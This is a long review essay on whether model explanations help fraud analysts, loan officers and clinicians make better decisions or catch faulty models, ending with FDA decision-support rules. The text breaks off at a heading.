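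The published formula has a sign error. Amarasinghe and colleagues give α as −3 because an approved fraud reduces revenue by three times its value. But the formula adds up losses, so α has to be positive. With −3, the losses in the example would be 80 − 300 = −$220, and analysts could improve their results by approving more fraud.

Their definition of regret, which is one minus realized revenue divided by possible revenue, confirms the correction. The seven approved sales bring in $2,800, the blocked sale still brings in an expected $320, and the fraud takes away $300. That leaves $2,820 of the possible $3,200, so regret is again 11.9%. The mistake seems to affect only the printed formula. All the reported regrets are positive, but the wrong sign would have made them negative because analysts missed at least half of the fraud with every display.

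### Better accuracy without better results

| Display | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
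| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score now raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, but its 0.6-point reduction in regret was not statistically significant. None of the three explanation methods differed significantly from the score alone in regret, accuracy or escalations.

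Accuracy rose without much effect on regret because the analysts mostly corrected the cheaper mistake, blocking legitimate payments. Suppose they review 1,000 payments of $100, of which 150 are fraudulent, and perfect decisions would bring in $340,000. At the rates in the table, analysts with the score block 57 fewer legitimate payments and catch one more fraud than analysts without it. This saves $4,860, or 1.4% of possible revenue. If they had instead caught 58 more frauds, accuracy would have risen just as much, but the merchant would have saved $17,400, or 5.1%. The measured improvement in regret was smaller than 1.4 points, probably because real payments differ in value.

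Over 1,000 payments, analysts using LIME would block 34 fewer legitimate payments than analysts using the score alone but miss 16 more frauds. They would make fewer mistakes overall, but the merchant would lose about $2,080 more. LIME had the highest accuracy of any display and also the highest regret, though both differences could be due to chance. An analyst who approved all 1,000 payments would be right 85% of the time, more often than analysts were with any display in the experiment, but would cost the merchant $45,000.

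Some of the weights are guesses. For example, the researchers couldn't tell from the data how often a blocked customer pays another way, so they assumed a 50% chance. They then recalculated regret over a range of weights, with an approved fraud costing from one to six times its value, and found no significant difference between displays for any combination.

The experiment could still have missed a real effect. Analysts reviewed only about 75 frauds with each display, so the gap between the 49% they caught with the score alone and the 39% they caught with LIME is about eight payments. A few expensive frauds can also change regret considerably. The results give no sign that explanations helped, but they don't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

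### Slower decisions and more confidence

The effect on speed was clearer. The score cut the average time per payment from 79 to 51 seconds, and adding TreeSHAP raised it to 67. TreeInterpreter also slowed the analysts significantly. Over 500 payments, TreeSHAP's extra 16 seconds per payment add up to more than two hours of work, with no demonstrated benefit.

These averages include ten extra minutes for every payment an analyst escalates for help. The score reduced escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment. The analysts' own time on each payment fell by only about six seconds.

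Escalations also explain why analysts seemed faster with random features than with TreeSHAP. Without the ten-minute penalty, they took about 49 seconds with random features and 48 with TreeSHAP, so the times are little evidence that analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful panels.

The analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the details alone, 24% with the score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. A merchant who chose a display by asking the analysts would probably have chosen LIME, which had the highest regret. The analysts' opinions weren't stable either, since in the earlier experiment they had rated LIME worst for helping them decide quickly.

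The analysts' confidence fell back when they saw the placebo displays at the end, so practice alone doesn't explain the earlier increase. They also rated the information on those screens much worse, even though the payment details and score were still there. So they could tell a reasonable explanation from a meaningless one, but this didn't improve their decisions.

### Why the explanations didn't help, and what analysts wanted

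Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relies on the same signals in the data as the analysts do. If so, it would have little of what Guo and colleagues call human-complementary value, and no explanation of its score could add much. The analysts also see mainly payments the model is uncertain about, and an explanation of a middling score often contains reasons both for and against suspecting fraud.

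Chen and Talwalkar add that simulated users gave the same negative result on the fraud data, which suggests that the analysts' inattention wasn't the only problem.

In interviews afterward, the analysts described using the explanations in different ways. One used them to find parts of the data to examine more closely. Another stopped using them when they didn't make sense, and worked faster as a result. A third double-checked them carefully and expected to speed up after coming to trust them. Amarasinghe and colleagues think that some of the checking happened only because of the experiment and that analysts might skip it in their normal work. If so, the explanations would slow analysts less in practice than they did in the experiment.

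The analysts asked for several improvements:

- reasons they could easily verify against the rest of the data
- a record of how accurate the explanations had been for earlier payments
- a comparison with how they or their team usually decide
- the most important information in one window, so they wouldn't have to scroll

Only some of these requests concern the model. The last would help analysts find the relevant facts even if there were no model. Chen and Talwalkar tested this kind of help in an experiment on matching papers to reviewers. Highlighting the sentences in which a paper and a reviewer's profile were most similar led to better matches than either the model's score alone or standard explanations. The highlights described the documents and didn't explain the model. This result is a reason to test highlights with fraud analysts, but it doesn't show that highlights would help them,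 because the participants weren't experts.

Three analysts are too few to show whether novices benefit more than experienced staff. The researchers also had to randomly assign payments, rather than analysts, to displays. Their results held when they adjusted for differences between the analysts.

The fixed order of the displays is a more serious problem. The analysts saw the details alone first, then the score, then the three real explanations, and the placebos last. They approved 72% of payments with the details alone, 81% with the score and about 86% with the placebos. They may have become more willing to approve over time regardless of the display, which would also have led them to miss more fraud. Mixing up the order would have separated this drift from the effect of each display. The analysts also got no feedback on their decisions.

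The payments date from 2019. All three explanation methods date from 2018 or earlier and list features. We can't tell from these results how analysts would do with counterfactuals, similar past payments, a readable fraud model, or reasons written by a current language model.

### Loan evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons

The evidence from lending is more favorable. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) describes a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. The experiment varied how much information evaluators had about applicants, whether a person took part in the decision, and whether the evaluator saw the machine's explanation. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only extensive information or only explanations. When they had both, significantly fewer borrowers defaulted than when the machine decided alone.

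Lu and Zhang attribute this to "active rethinking", in which evaluators connected features they had newly noticed with others that were easy to overlook and could correct the machine's mistakes. The gap in outcomes between men and women also shrank.

A lower default rate doesn't by itself show that decisions improved, because a lender can reduce defaults by refusing more people. A related paper, *The Power of Disagreement*, describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators worked with limited or rich information, and with or without the algorithm's rationale. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), co-author Lu said that evaluators and the algorithm working together rejected fewer qualified applicants without approving significantly more people who went on to default.

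According to Lu, evaluators who saw the rationale didn't override the algorithm much more often, but their overrides were more accurate. Suppose an algorithm is wrong about 10 of 100 applications, and an evaluator overrides 10 of its recommendations. If four of the overrides correct a mistake and six introduce one, wrong decisions rise to 12. If seven correct a mistake and three introduce one, they fall to six. The override rate is the same in both cases, so a lender that tracked only that rate would miss the improvement.

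*The Power of Disagreement* reports that noticing apparent contradictions in the algorithm's output helped evaluators disagree with it at the right time. For instance, an algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant while listing steady income and a clean repayment record among its main factors. General differences between how the evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not better results, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

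This is the best evidence that explanations can help experts in finance. Professionals making decisions for a real lender became better at judging when to overrule the model, which is the right kind of benefit. The result is also a reason to want faithful explanations, because if the listed factors didn't reflect what drove the recommendation, an apparent contradiction might be a fault in the explanation rather than in the decision.

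Lu and Zhang worked on both papers and varied the same conditions in each, so the papers may describe the same experiment, and a lender shouldn't treat one as confirming the other. Lu and Zhang found that evaluators added value only when they had both extensive information and explanations. But according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, by the editors who published *The Power of Disagreement*, people and algorithms together did better than either alone in all four combinations of information and explanation. The papers may measure the benefit differently, but the disagreement makes it unclear how much of the benefit depends on the explanation.

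Microloans may also be unusual. Evaluators in both papers could see information about an applicant beyond the algorithm's recommendation, and the algorithm's mistakes were rare but recognizable. The fraud analysts also had plenty of information, but they worked mainly on cases that were difficult for the model.

### What loan officers know that the model doesn't

A loan officer can improve on a good model most easily by having information the model lacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses, where officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they collected and used more soft information (facts that don't fit easily into a database, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the shop). They added less when their own interests conflicted with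 the lender's. The study was observational and didn't test explanations, but it suggests that officers need to know what information the model lacks.

Experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, which the special issue's introduction summarizes, tested whether it helps to tell people which inputs an algorithm uses. People predicted demand with the algorithm's help, and sometimes had private information that it lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's using the same weights every time, whether or not their private information was valuable. A loan officer who always weighted the two equally, and who estimated a 10% risk of default when the model estimated 30%, would settle on 20% even after learning something decisive from the applicant. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced this tendency.

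A list of inputs reveals very little about a model's calculations, but a lender can provide one for any model. A trial of explanations for credit officers could easily include a group that sees this list, alongside a group that sees only the prediction.

### Explanations that people prefer not to see

In the experiments for *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's default predictions to help decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. When explanations showed that the AI penalized borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to reject its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable.

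When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they still wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided them less if the explanations seemed purely financial or if the borrowers' demographics were hidden. The paper interprets this avoidance as willful ignorance, since people who didn't know about the discrimination could profit from it with a clear conscience.

As in the case of the rejected trans applicant, these explanations would count as harmful if judged by repayment alone. A bank that also counted unfair treatment as a harm couldn't rely on officers to choose to open the explanations if their pay gave them a reason not to.

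In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations that complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. The fraud analysts made the opposite mistake and gained confidence from explanations that didn't help. How much people want an explanation is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps them. However, the second experiment took place in a lab, according to its trial registry entry, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, and credit officers with training and legal duties might behave differently.

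### The missing tests with bankers, investigators and auditors

Many other lending experiments use loan decisions as a convenient task and don't study credit officers. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) chose loan approval partly because most laypeople are familiar with it, and gave participants 11 facts about each applicant. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) isolates the effect of explanations better because it compares an AI prediction alone with the same prediction plus similar applicants, SHAP values, a rule or counterfactuals. But each participant decides only eight loan requests after eight for practice, so they have far less experience with the task than a career lender.

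Field experiments with bank staff often test something other than whether explanations improve decisions. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to test whether customers benefit when a human adviser is involved in AI-based investment advice. According to the special issue's introduction, the adviser's involvement didn't reduce the quality of the advice and made customers more willing to follow it, especially for riskier investments. Customers didn't think the advice was better, but they trusted it more. An explanation might affect customers similarly, so a bank shouldn't treat their willingness to follow advice as evidence that the explanation improved it.

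Two registered studies involve loan officers more directly. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, planned to give a random group of a bank's loan officers an AI assistant from September 2025 to September 2026. The assistant is built from general AI models and the bank's lending records. The study compares approval rates and the performance of approved loans between officers with and without the assistant. This can show whether the assistant as a whole is useful, but not whether any reasons it gives are useful. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, vary the type of AI signal that loan officers see and adapt it to each officer's past decisions, but they don't vary explanations.

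An obvious next trial would test reasons written by language models. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) argues that lists of numbers often fail to connect the facts of a case to the decision in a way that a broad audience can understand and act on, and that many existing methods assume tabular data, while some business decisions depend on free text. A written account of a loan application could be easier to use for both reasons. But a fluent account could also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, as GPT-4V's rationales did for laypeople judging moles.

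None of these experiments shows whether such an account helps a bank's credit officer make better decisions than the prediction alone. They also didn't include money-laundering investigators or auditors, and the results for fraud analysts may not apply to those groups. Unlike a merchant that has missed a fraud, a bank may never find out that a customer it cleared was laundering money. Researchers could test investigators on old cases that courts have since decided, but those would include few of the schemes that nobody detected.

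## Whether experts can detect a faulty model from its explanation

Supporters of transparency expect it to matter most when a model is wrong, because an expert who can see the reason for an output should be able to spot a bad reason and overrule the model. If experts can do this, faithful explanations will also tend to be helpful, and the two main views will mostly lead to the same choices about what to show. If they can't, a hospital or bank may pay for faithful explanations that leave its patients or customers no safer.

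### Four combinations of faithfulness and helpfulness

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) uses a thought experiment to separate faithfulness from plausibility. Suppose an explanation accurately describes how system A works and convinces its reader. Someone then replaces A with system B, which works differently, but keeps the same explanation. The explanation is as convincing as before but no longer faithful. If B also gives the same answers as A, the reader will make the same decisions, so an explanation can stop being faithful without becoming less helpful.

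| | Decisions improve | Decisions don't improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | A credit model gives an unpaid loan as its main reason for refusing an applicant. The officer has proof that the applicant repaid it, and approves the new loan. | A heat map shows that a pneumonia model relies on the patient's bones. The physician accepts the diagnosis anyway. |
| **Unfaithful** | A melanoma model responds to a ruler in the photograph, but the text beside it mentions an irregular border. The dermatologist checks the border and rightly orders a biopsy. | The same model gives the same text for a harmless mole that a nurse has measured with a ruler. The dermatologist believes it and removes the mole. |

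The heat map comes from a real experiment, and the other examples are invented. The two melanoma examples use the same model and text and differ only in the patient. A clinic might therefore find that the text helps on average but not when the model is wrong.

Suppose the clinic tries the text on 1,000 moles, and the model classifies 950 of them correctly. The text leads dermatologists to accept more of the model's correct answers, which adds 38 right decisions. It also makes the model's errors more convincing, so dermatologists catch 15 fewer of the 50. Overall, they make 23 more right decisions. But if the 38 are needless biopsies avoided, the 15 are missed melanomas, and a missed melanoma does ten times as much harm as a needless biopsy, the text does about four times as much harm as good.

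Helpfulness depends on how much harm errors do, so this text would fail a trial that measured helpfulness properly. A harder case is a text that passes such a trial because the model rarely failed during it. In the example, even if every mistake mattered equally, the gain would disappear once the model was wrong about 12% of moles instead of 5%. A new camera could raise the error rate that much, and the text would look as convincing as before.

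An average benefit therefore justifies an unfaithful explanation only if the trial included plenty of the model's errors and the clinic keeps checking how common those errors are. The clinic could also reduce the danger by labeling the text as a separate description of the mole. Dermatologists could still use it to check the border, but they would have no reason to think the model had checked the border too.

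### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the most direct test of whether experts can catch a faulty model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

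Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's ratings with heat maps and 231 to see the ratings alone. The second group was a prediction-only arm, which many other experiments lack. Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with ratings from a standard model, and three with ratings from a deliberately biased one.

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

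| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse with the maps to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians about 4 points less accurate than with no AI. The maps also added 1.5 points with the standard model, only slightly less than with the biased models, so there is little sign that clinicians used them as a warning.

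Each clinician in the experiment saw only three biased ratings and so had little chance to discover a pattern. But the researchers made detection easier by choosing biases that the maps would reveal. A hospital can't count on its own model's faults being so visible.

An explanation helps an expert correct an error only if it shows the fault and the expert notices the sign, recognizes it as a fault and acts on it. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time when the previous ones have succeeded, experts will correct only 41% of the errors. In this experiment the maps showed the fault, so the failure came at a later step. The accuracy figures don't show whether clinicians overlooked the highlighted bones, saw them but didn't know what they meant, or had doubts but followed the rating.

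### Faults that the explanation doesn't show

An explanation can also fail by hiding the model's fault. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built explanations to do this. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

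They also built three simple models that imitated its predictions. Forty-one of the students each saw either the original rules or one of the imitations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation using all four facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation using none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
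| Imitation using only jail terms and missed court dates | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but a few unusual students could not account for the gap between 9.1% and 88%. The experiment supports Rudin's objection to explanations that imitate a model. It also supports the case for readable models, because nearly every student who saw the real rules rejected them.

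Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can agree with a model on every case and still be wrong about which facts the model uses. This happens if, for example, two facts about defendants always have the same value and the model uses one while the explanation uses the other. Facts that are only correlated, like race and criminal history in the COMPAS dispute, can cause the same problem without anyone intending it.

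Heat maps can fail to reveal errors in ordinary use too. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two X-ray models on images from a US research hospital. They tested both models at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, where each model made 303,768 decisions in total across the four sites. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were wrong, depending on the model and site.

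A map that highlights areas outside the chest seems suspicious, so Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. They tested how well that measure separated correct reports from wrong ones, using a score where guessing gets 0.5. It scored between 0.48 and 0.62, while the models' confidence scored between 0.61 and 0.69. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one model's reports were wrong. Keeping only the half of the reports with the highest confidence lowered that to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the most chest-centered maps.

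Combining the maps with the models' confidence didn't meaningfully improve error detection at any site. For one model it made detection worse in Hanoi, because the relation between maps and errors there was the reverse of the one at the training hospital. A rule that staff learn at one hospital, such as "distrust scattered maps", may therefore mislead them at another.

This is probably because a model that confidently reports disease in a healthy patient is usually responding to something in the chest, as it does when disease is present. No radiologists took part, and a radiologist might notice that a map marks a healthy part of the lung, which this measure would miss. But the maps also often mark the wrong area when disease is present. On one set of images, the brightest point fell inside the diseased area for at most 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists chose.

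### Faults that readers overlook

Showing people exactly how a model works may not help them notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018), 3,800 laypeople across four experiments estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. They all saw the same apartments and the same or nearly the same model prices, but only some also saw the formula behind those prices.

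The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms the apartment had. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the price. Anyone who read the formula could have worked this out, yet in the first two experiments, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment, and their later experiments support this. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, the formula made them worse again, except when they saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning also improved their estimates.

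These participants weren't experts, and an estate agent would probably notice a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. But a busy physician reading a 56-term pneumonia model could overlook an unusual patient in much the same way. The warning is a simple remedy, and a hospital can use it with any model because it describes the patient rather than the model's reasoning.

People are also likely to miss a fault if they don't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained faulty image models that relied on a hospital's tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. One model, which estimated age from hand X-rays, had learned to treat the tag as a sign that the patient hadn't reached puberty.

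When an X-ray included the tag, heat maps usually marked it. But they often also marked it for models that ignored the tag, which would give a reviewer a false alarm. For X-rays without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that the model was faulty. The maps didn't reliably reveal the blurred background even when the researchers knew it was there.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was fit to deploy, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for faulty classifiers was 4 without explanations and 3 with them, so explanations made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the classifiers. When the researchers warned participants about possible faults, the median was 2 with one explanation method, TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the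 user names in advance, such as the tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that unknown faults may be detectable from some post hoc explanations. It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal such faults. A good result would mean that the explanation contains a trace of the fault, but a person would still have to find that trace.

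### Telling a bad diagnosis from a bad explanation

A reader who notices something strange in an explanation has to decide whether the model relied on a bad reason or the explanation describes a good one badly.

In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each assessed 80 chest X-rays with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. Three radiologists rated how medically correct each explanation was, but not how faithful it was to the model's reasoning.

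Kayser and colleagues found that explanations helped when their quality matched the quality of the advice. For example, when the model wrongly suggested a collapsed area of lung, its poor explanation helped people notice the mistake. But in another case the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave a medically sound explanation, which misled people into agreeing. Poor explanations also made people doubt correct diagnoses. People relied too much on the model when they had only written explanations, and adding a heat map reduced this.

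Even if a model's explanations look poor more often when its diagnoses are wrong, most of the diagnoses with poor explanations can still be right. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its explanations look poor for 60% of its wrong diagnoses and 30% of its right ones. In 100 cases, 18 wrong diagnoses and 21 right ones will have poor explanations. A physician who rejects every diagnosis with a poor explanation will therefore reject more right diagnoses than wrong ones, and this imbalance will grow if the model becomes more accurate while those two percentages stay the same.

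A well-written explanation can hide a strange input. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers to judge forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Some of the forecasts came with plain-English explanations of their SHAP values. Similar explanations had scored high for plausibility and coherence in earlier work, but these didn't significantly improve the language models' accuracy on any of the five tasks. Explanations of a different week raised the language models' confidence about as much as the correct ones did.

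For one task, Lukassen and colleagues altered the forecasting model's inputs so that past electricity use looked far too low in cold seasons and far too high in warm ones. Readers identified 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without the explanatory text, but only 15% with it. The text also led them to call more of the normal forecasts reliable (98.3% instead of 95.0%), so it seems to have made them more trusting in general. It accurately reported the SHAP values for the altered inputs, so a faithful explanation can make readers worse at detecting unreliable forecasts, not just fail to help them.

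This experiment is only weak evidence about people, and both language models are now old. GPT-4V's rationales had a similar effect on laypeople judging moles, but professionals may be less impressed by empty text. The fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study rated placebo explanations much worse than real ones.

### From doubt to a better decision

An expert who suspects that a model is wrong may still not know the right answer. In the study of biased models, clinicians who realized that a pneumonia rating was based on the patient's bones could only ignore it and rely on their own judgment, which was right 73% of the time. It is also hard to ignore a number after seeing it. People who saw the model's price for the apartments with too many bathrooms gave higher estimates, on average, than people who had no model, even though many of them adjusted the price downward.

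Experts can also act on an explanation and make things worse, as some neurosurgeons did in the heat-map study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed.

In a more recent survey, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians about several kinds of explanation. Most (88%) agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, but half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. The figure for trust combines all the kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show how many physicians would have trusted the same diagnoses without one.

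### Review before deployment and at the bedside

Explanations have a better record when people use them to examine a model before it is used on patients. Doctors found the asthma rule in the pneumonia model this way. *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) reports that Zech and colleagues used heat maps to discover that X-ray models relied on the markers for the patient's left and right sides. Clinicians in the study of biased models saw similar heat maps, but one patient at a time.

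Suppose a fault affects one patient in 50. A physician who sees ten of the model's outputs a week will see the fault about once every five weeks, and will probably dismiss each case as a quirk. A reviewer who collects 1,000 outputs will have about 20 examples to compare. The reviewer also has no patient waiting, and can edit the images to test a suspicion.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, describes a review of five dermatology AI devices in which physicians took part. An image generator produced altered skin photographs to show what would change a device's answer, and physicians described the differences in medical terms. According to *More than skin deep* (2024), an article from the University of Washington's Allen School, this shows where a device departs from the factors that dermatologists consider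 significant. A physician at the bedside can only work around such a problem, but according to Stanford HAI, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, this kind of review gives developers the chance to correct it.

The altered photographs can mislead reviewers too. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a change in such an image may reflect the tendencies of the generator rather than the model under review. For example, a generator that tends to darken the skin around moles could make reviewers think the device responds to skin tone. The paper's own method uses no generator. It transfers to the new image the parts of other images that the model already uses as evidence.

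Reviewers are also starting to automate the search. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an audit related to a model that detects pneumothorax, or air around the lung. Software splits a network's internal representation of X-rays into separate features. For each feature, a language model examines the five X-rays in which it is strongest and rates from 0 to 10 how likely it is to be a false cue. One false cue is a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A model that relies on drains would do well on old records but could miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Reviewers don't need to suspect drains in advance to run this kind of audit, but someone still has to check the ratings.

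Review before deployment can also fail. The law students and the people rating dog-breed classifiers were deciding whether to deploy a model, and most of them accepted bad ones or remained undecided. Reviewers did better when they could ask about a particular fault. In a small follow-up, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six students question the bail model, for example about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

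A readable model gives reviewers another way to find faults they hadn't thought of. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading apartments after reading the formula and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The formula distracted participants but helped the researchers, who were looking for weaknesses and had time to think about them.

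Some faults appear only after a hospital installs a model. When Chapagai and colleagues moved one of their models to Stanford, the share of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The model could still rank patients by risk, but the cutoff from the training hospital did not suit Stanford. A display that explains only positive findings would have given Stanford's physicians no explanation to examine for the cases the model missed. Checking the model against a sample of local patients would have exposed the problem quickly, and the hospital could then have changed the cutoff.

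These results suggest giving the two groups different tasks. Reviewers can look for bad rules, since they have many cases and can change the model. Physicians are better placed to notice that a patient is unusual or that an input is wrong, and a short warning or a list of inputs may help them more than a heat map.

### Whether heat maps are a fair test of transparency

Defenders of transparency can reply that the study of biased models tested only heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a model but not how it used them. Clinicians had to work out that highlighted bones meant the model was relying on age. Jabbour herself told the University of Michigan that researchers need to develop better ways to communicate a model's reasons.

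Radiologists who often see poor heat maps may also learn to ignore strange ones. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists evaluated heat maps from a model for diagnosing a muscle disease. They complained of "very broad and generic" highlights and of marks in the wrong places. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. If highlights are often in the wrong place, a radiologist has little reason to be alarmed by another one on a bone.

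The reply is reasonable. A readable model that listed "aged 80 or over: +35 points" under pneumonia would have shown the bias much more clearly than a highlighted patch of bone. The bail experiment gives the reply some support, since almost all the students who read the real rules saw what was wrong with them. But the students were looking for unacceptable rules, and the rules explicitly mentioned race and gender.

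The apartment experiments are evidence against the idea that seeing a model's rules reveals its faults, because participants could see the whole formula and still missed its worst mistakes. The two results are consistent if detection depends on the kind of fault. Using race in a bail decision is wrong for every defendant, so reading the rule is enough to find the fault. Adding $350,000 for a bathroom is sensible for most apartments but wrong for a few, so the reader has to notice the unusual case as well as understand the rule. Transparency may therefore work well for detecting rules that are always unacceptable but poorly for detecting rules that fail only for rare patients. None of these studies gave clinicians a readable model with a hidden bias, so whether transparency would help them find one remains untested.

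## What medical and financial regulators require, and for whom

Clinicians often miss a model's faults even when an explanation reveals them, yet US law exempts some medical software from regulation on the assumption that clinicians can check its advice. Banking supervisors rely instead on the specialists who review a bank's models. Consumer law in the US and Europe entitles people to reasons for decisions that went against them. A rule can therefore require an explanation to give insight into the model, support a decision, or tell the person affected why it was made. An explanation that meets one of these requirements may fail another.

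### Medical advice that a clinician can check

US law generally treats software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. Congress created an exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

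1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

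The current guidance dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced a version from January 6. It isn't binding, and developers can satisfy the statute in other ways.

The first criterion rules out most of the medical models whose explanations researchers have tested. A model that analyzes skin photographs, chest X-rays or brain scans is a device, however faithful its heat maps are. The fourth criterion matters mainly for software that works from patient records.

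To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, and how to obtain them;
- in plain language, how the developer built and validated it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

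One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests treatments for kidney failure by matching a patient's record against clinical guidelines. It lists the guidelines, shows how the patient meets their criteria, and reports whether any expected data were missing. A physician can follow all of its reasoning, much as they could with a short scoring table.

Neural networks are harder to fit into this scheme. The FDA wants plain-language background however complex or secret the software is, and it thinks clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to their patient. But it accepts "AI/ML techniques" as a general method that a developer might describe, and doesn't recommend measuring whether an explanation is faithful. A developer could argue that disclosing the training data, the inputs and the validation results is enough. The rule is therefore closer to requiring support for the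 clinician's decision than to requiring insight into the model.

Also, developers can meet this demand without showing that the support works. The agency notes only that some developers may need usability testing. A useful test would give clinicians a set of recommendations, including some that are wrong because a laboratory result is missing, and count how many of the wrong ones they catch.

### Urgent decisions

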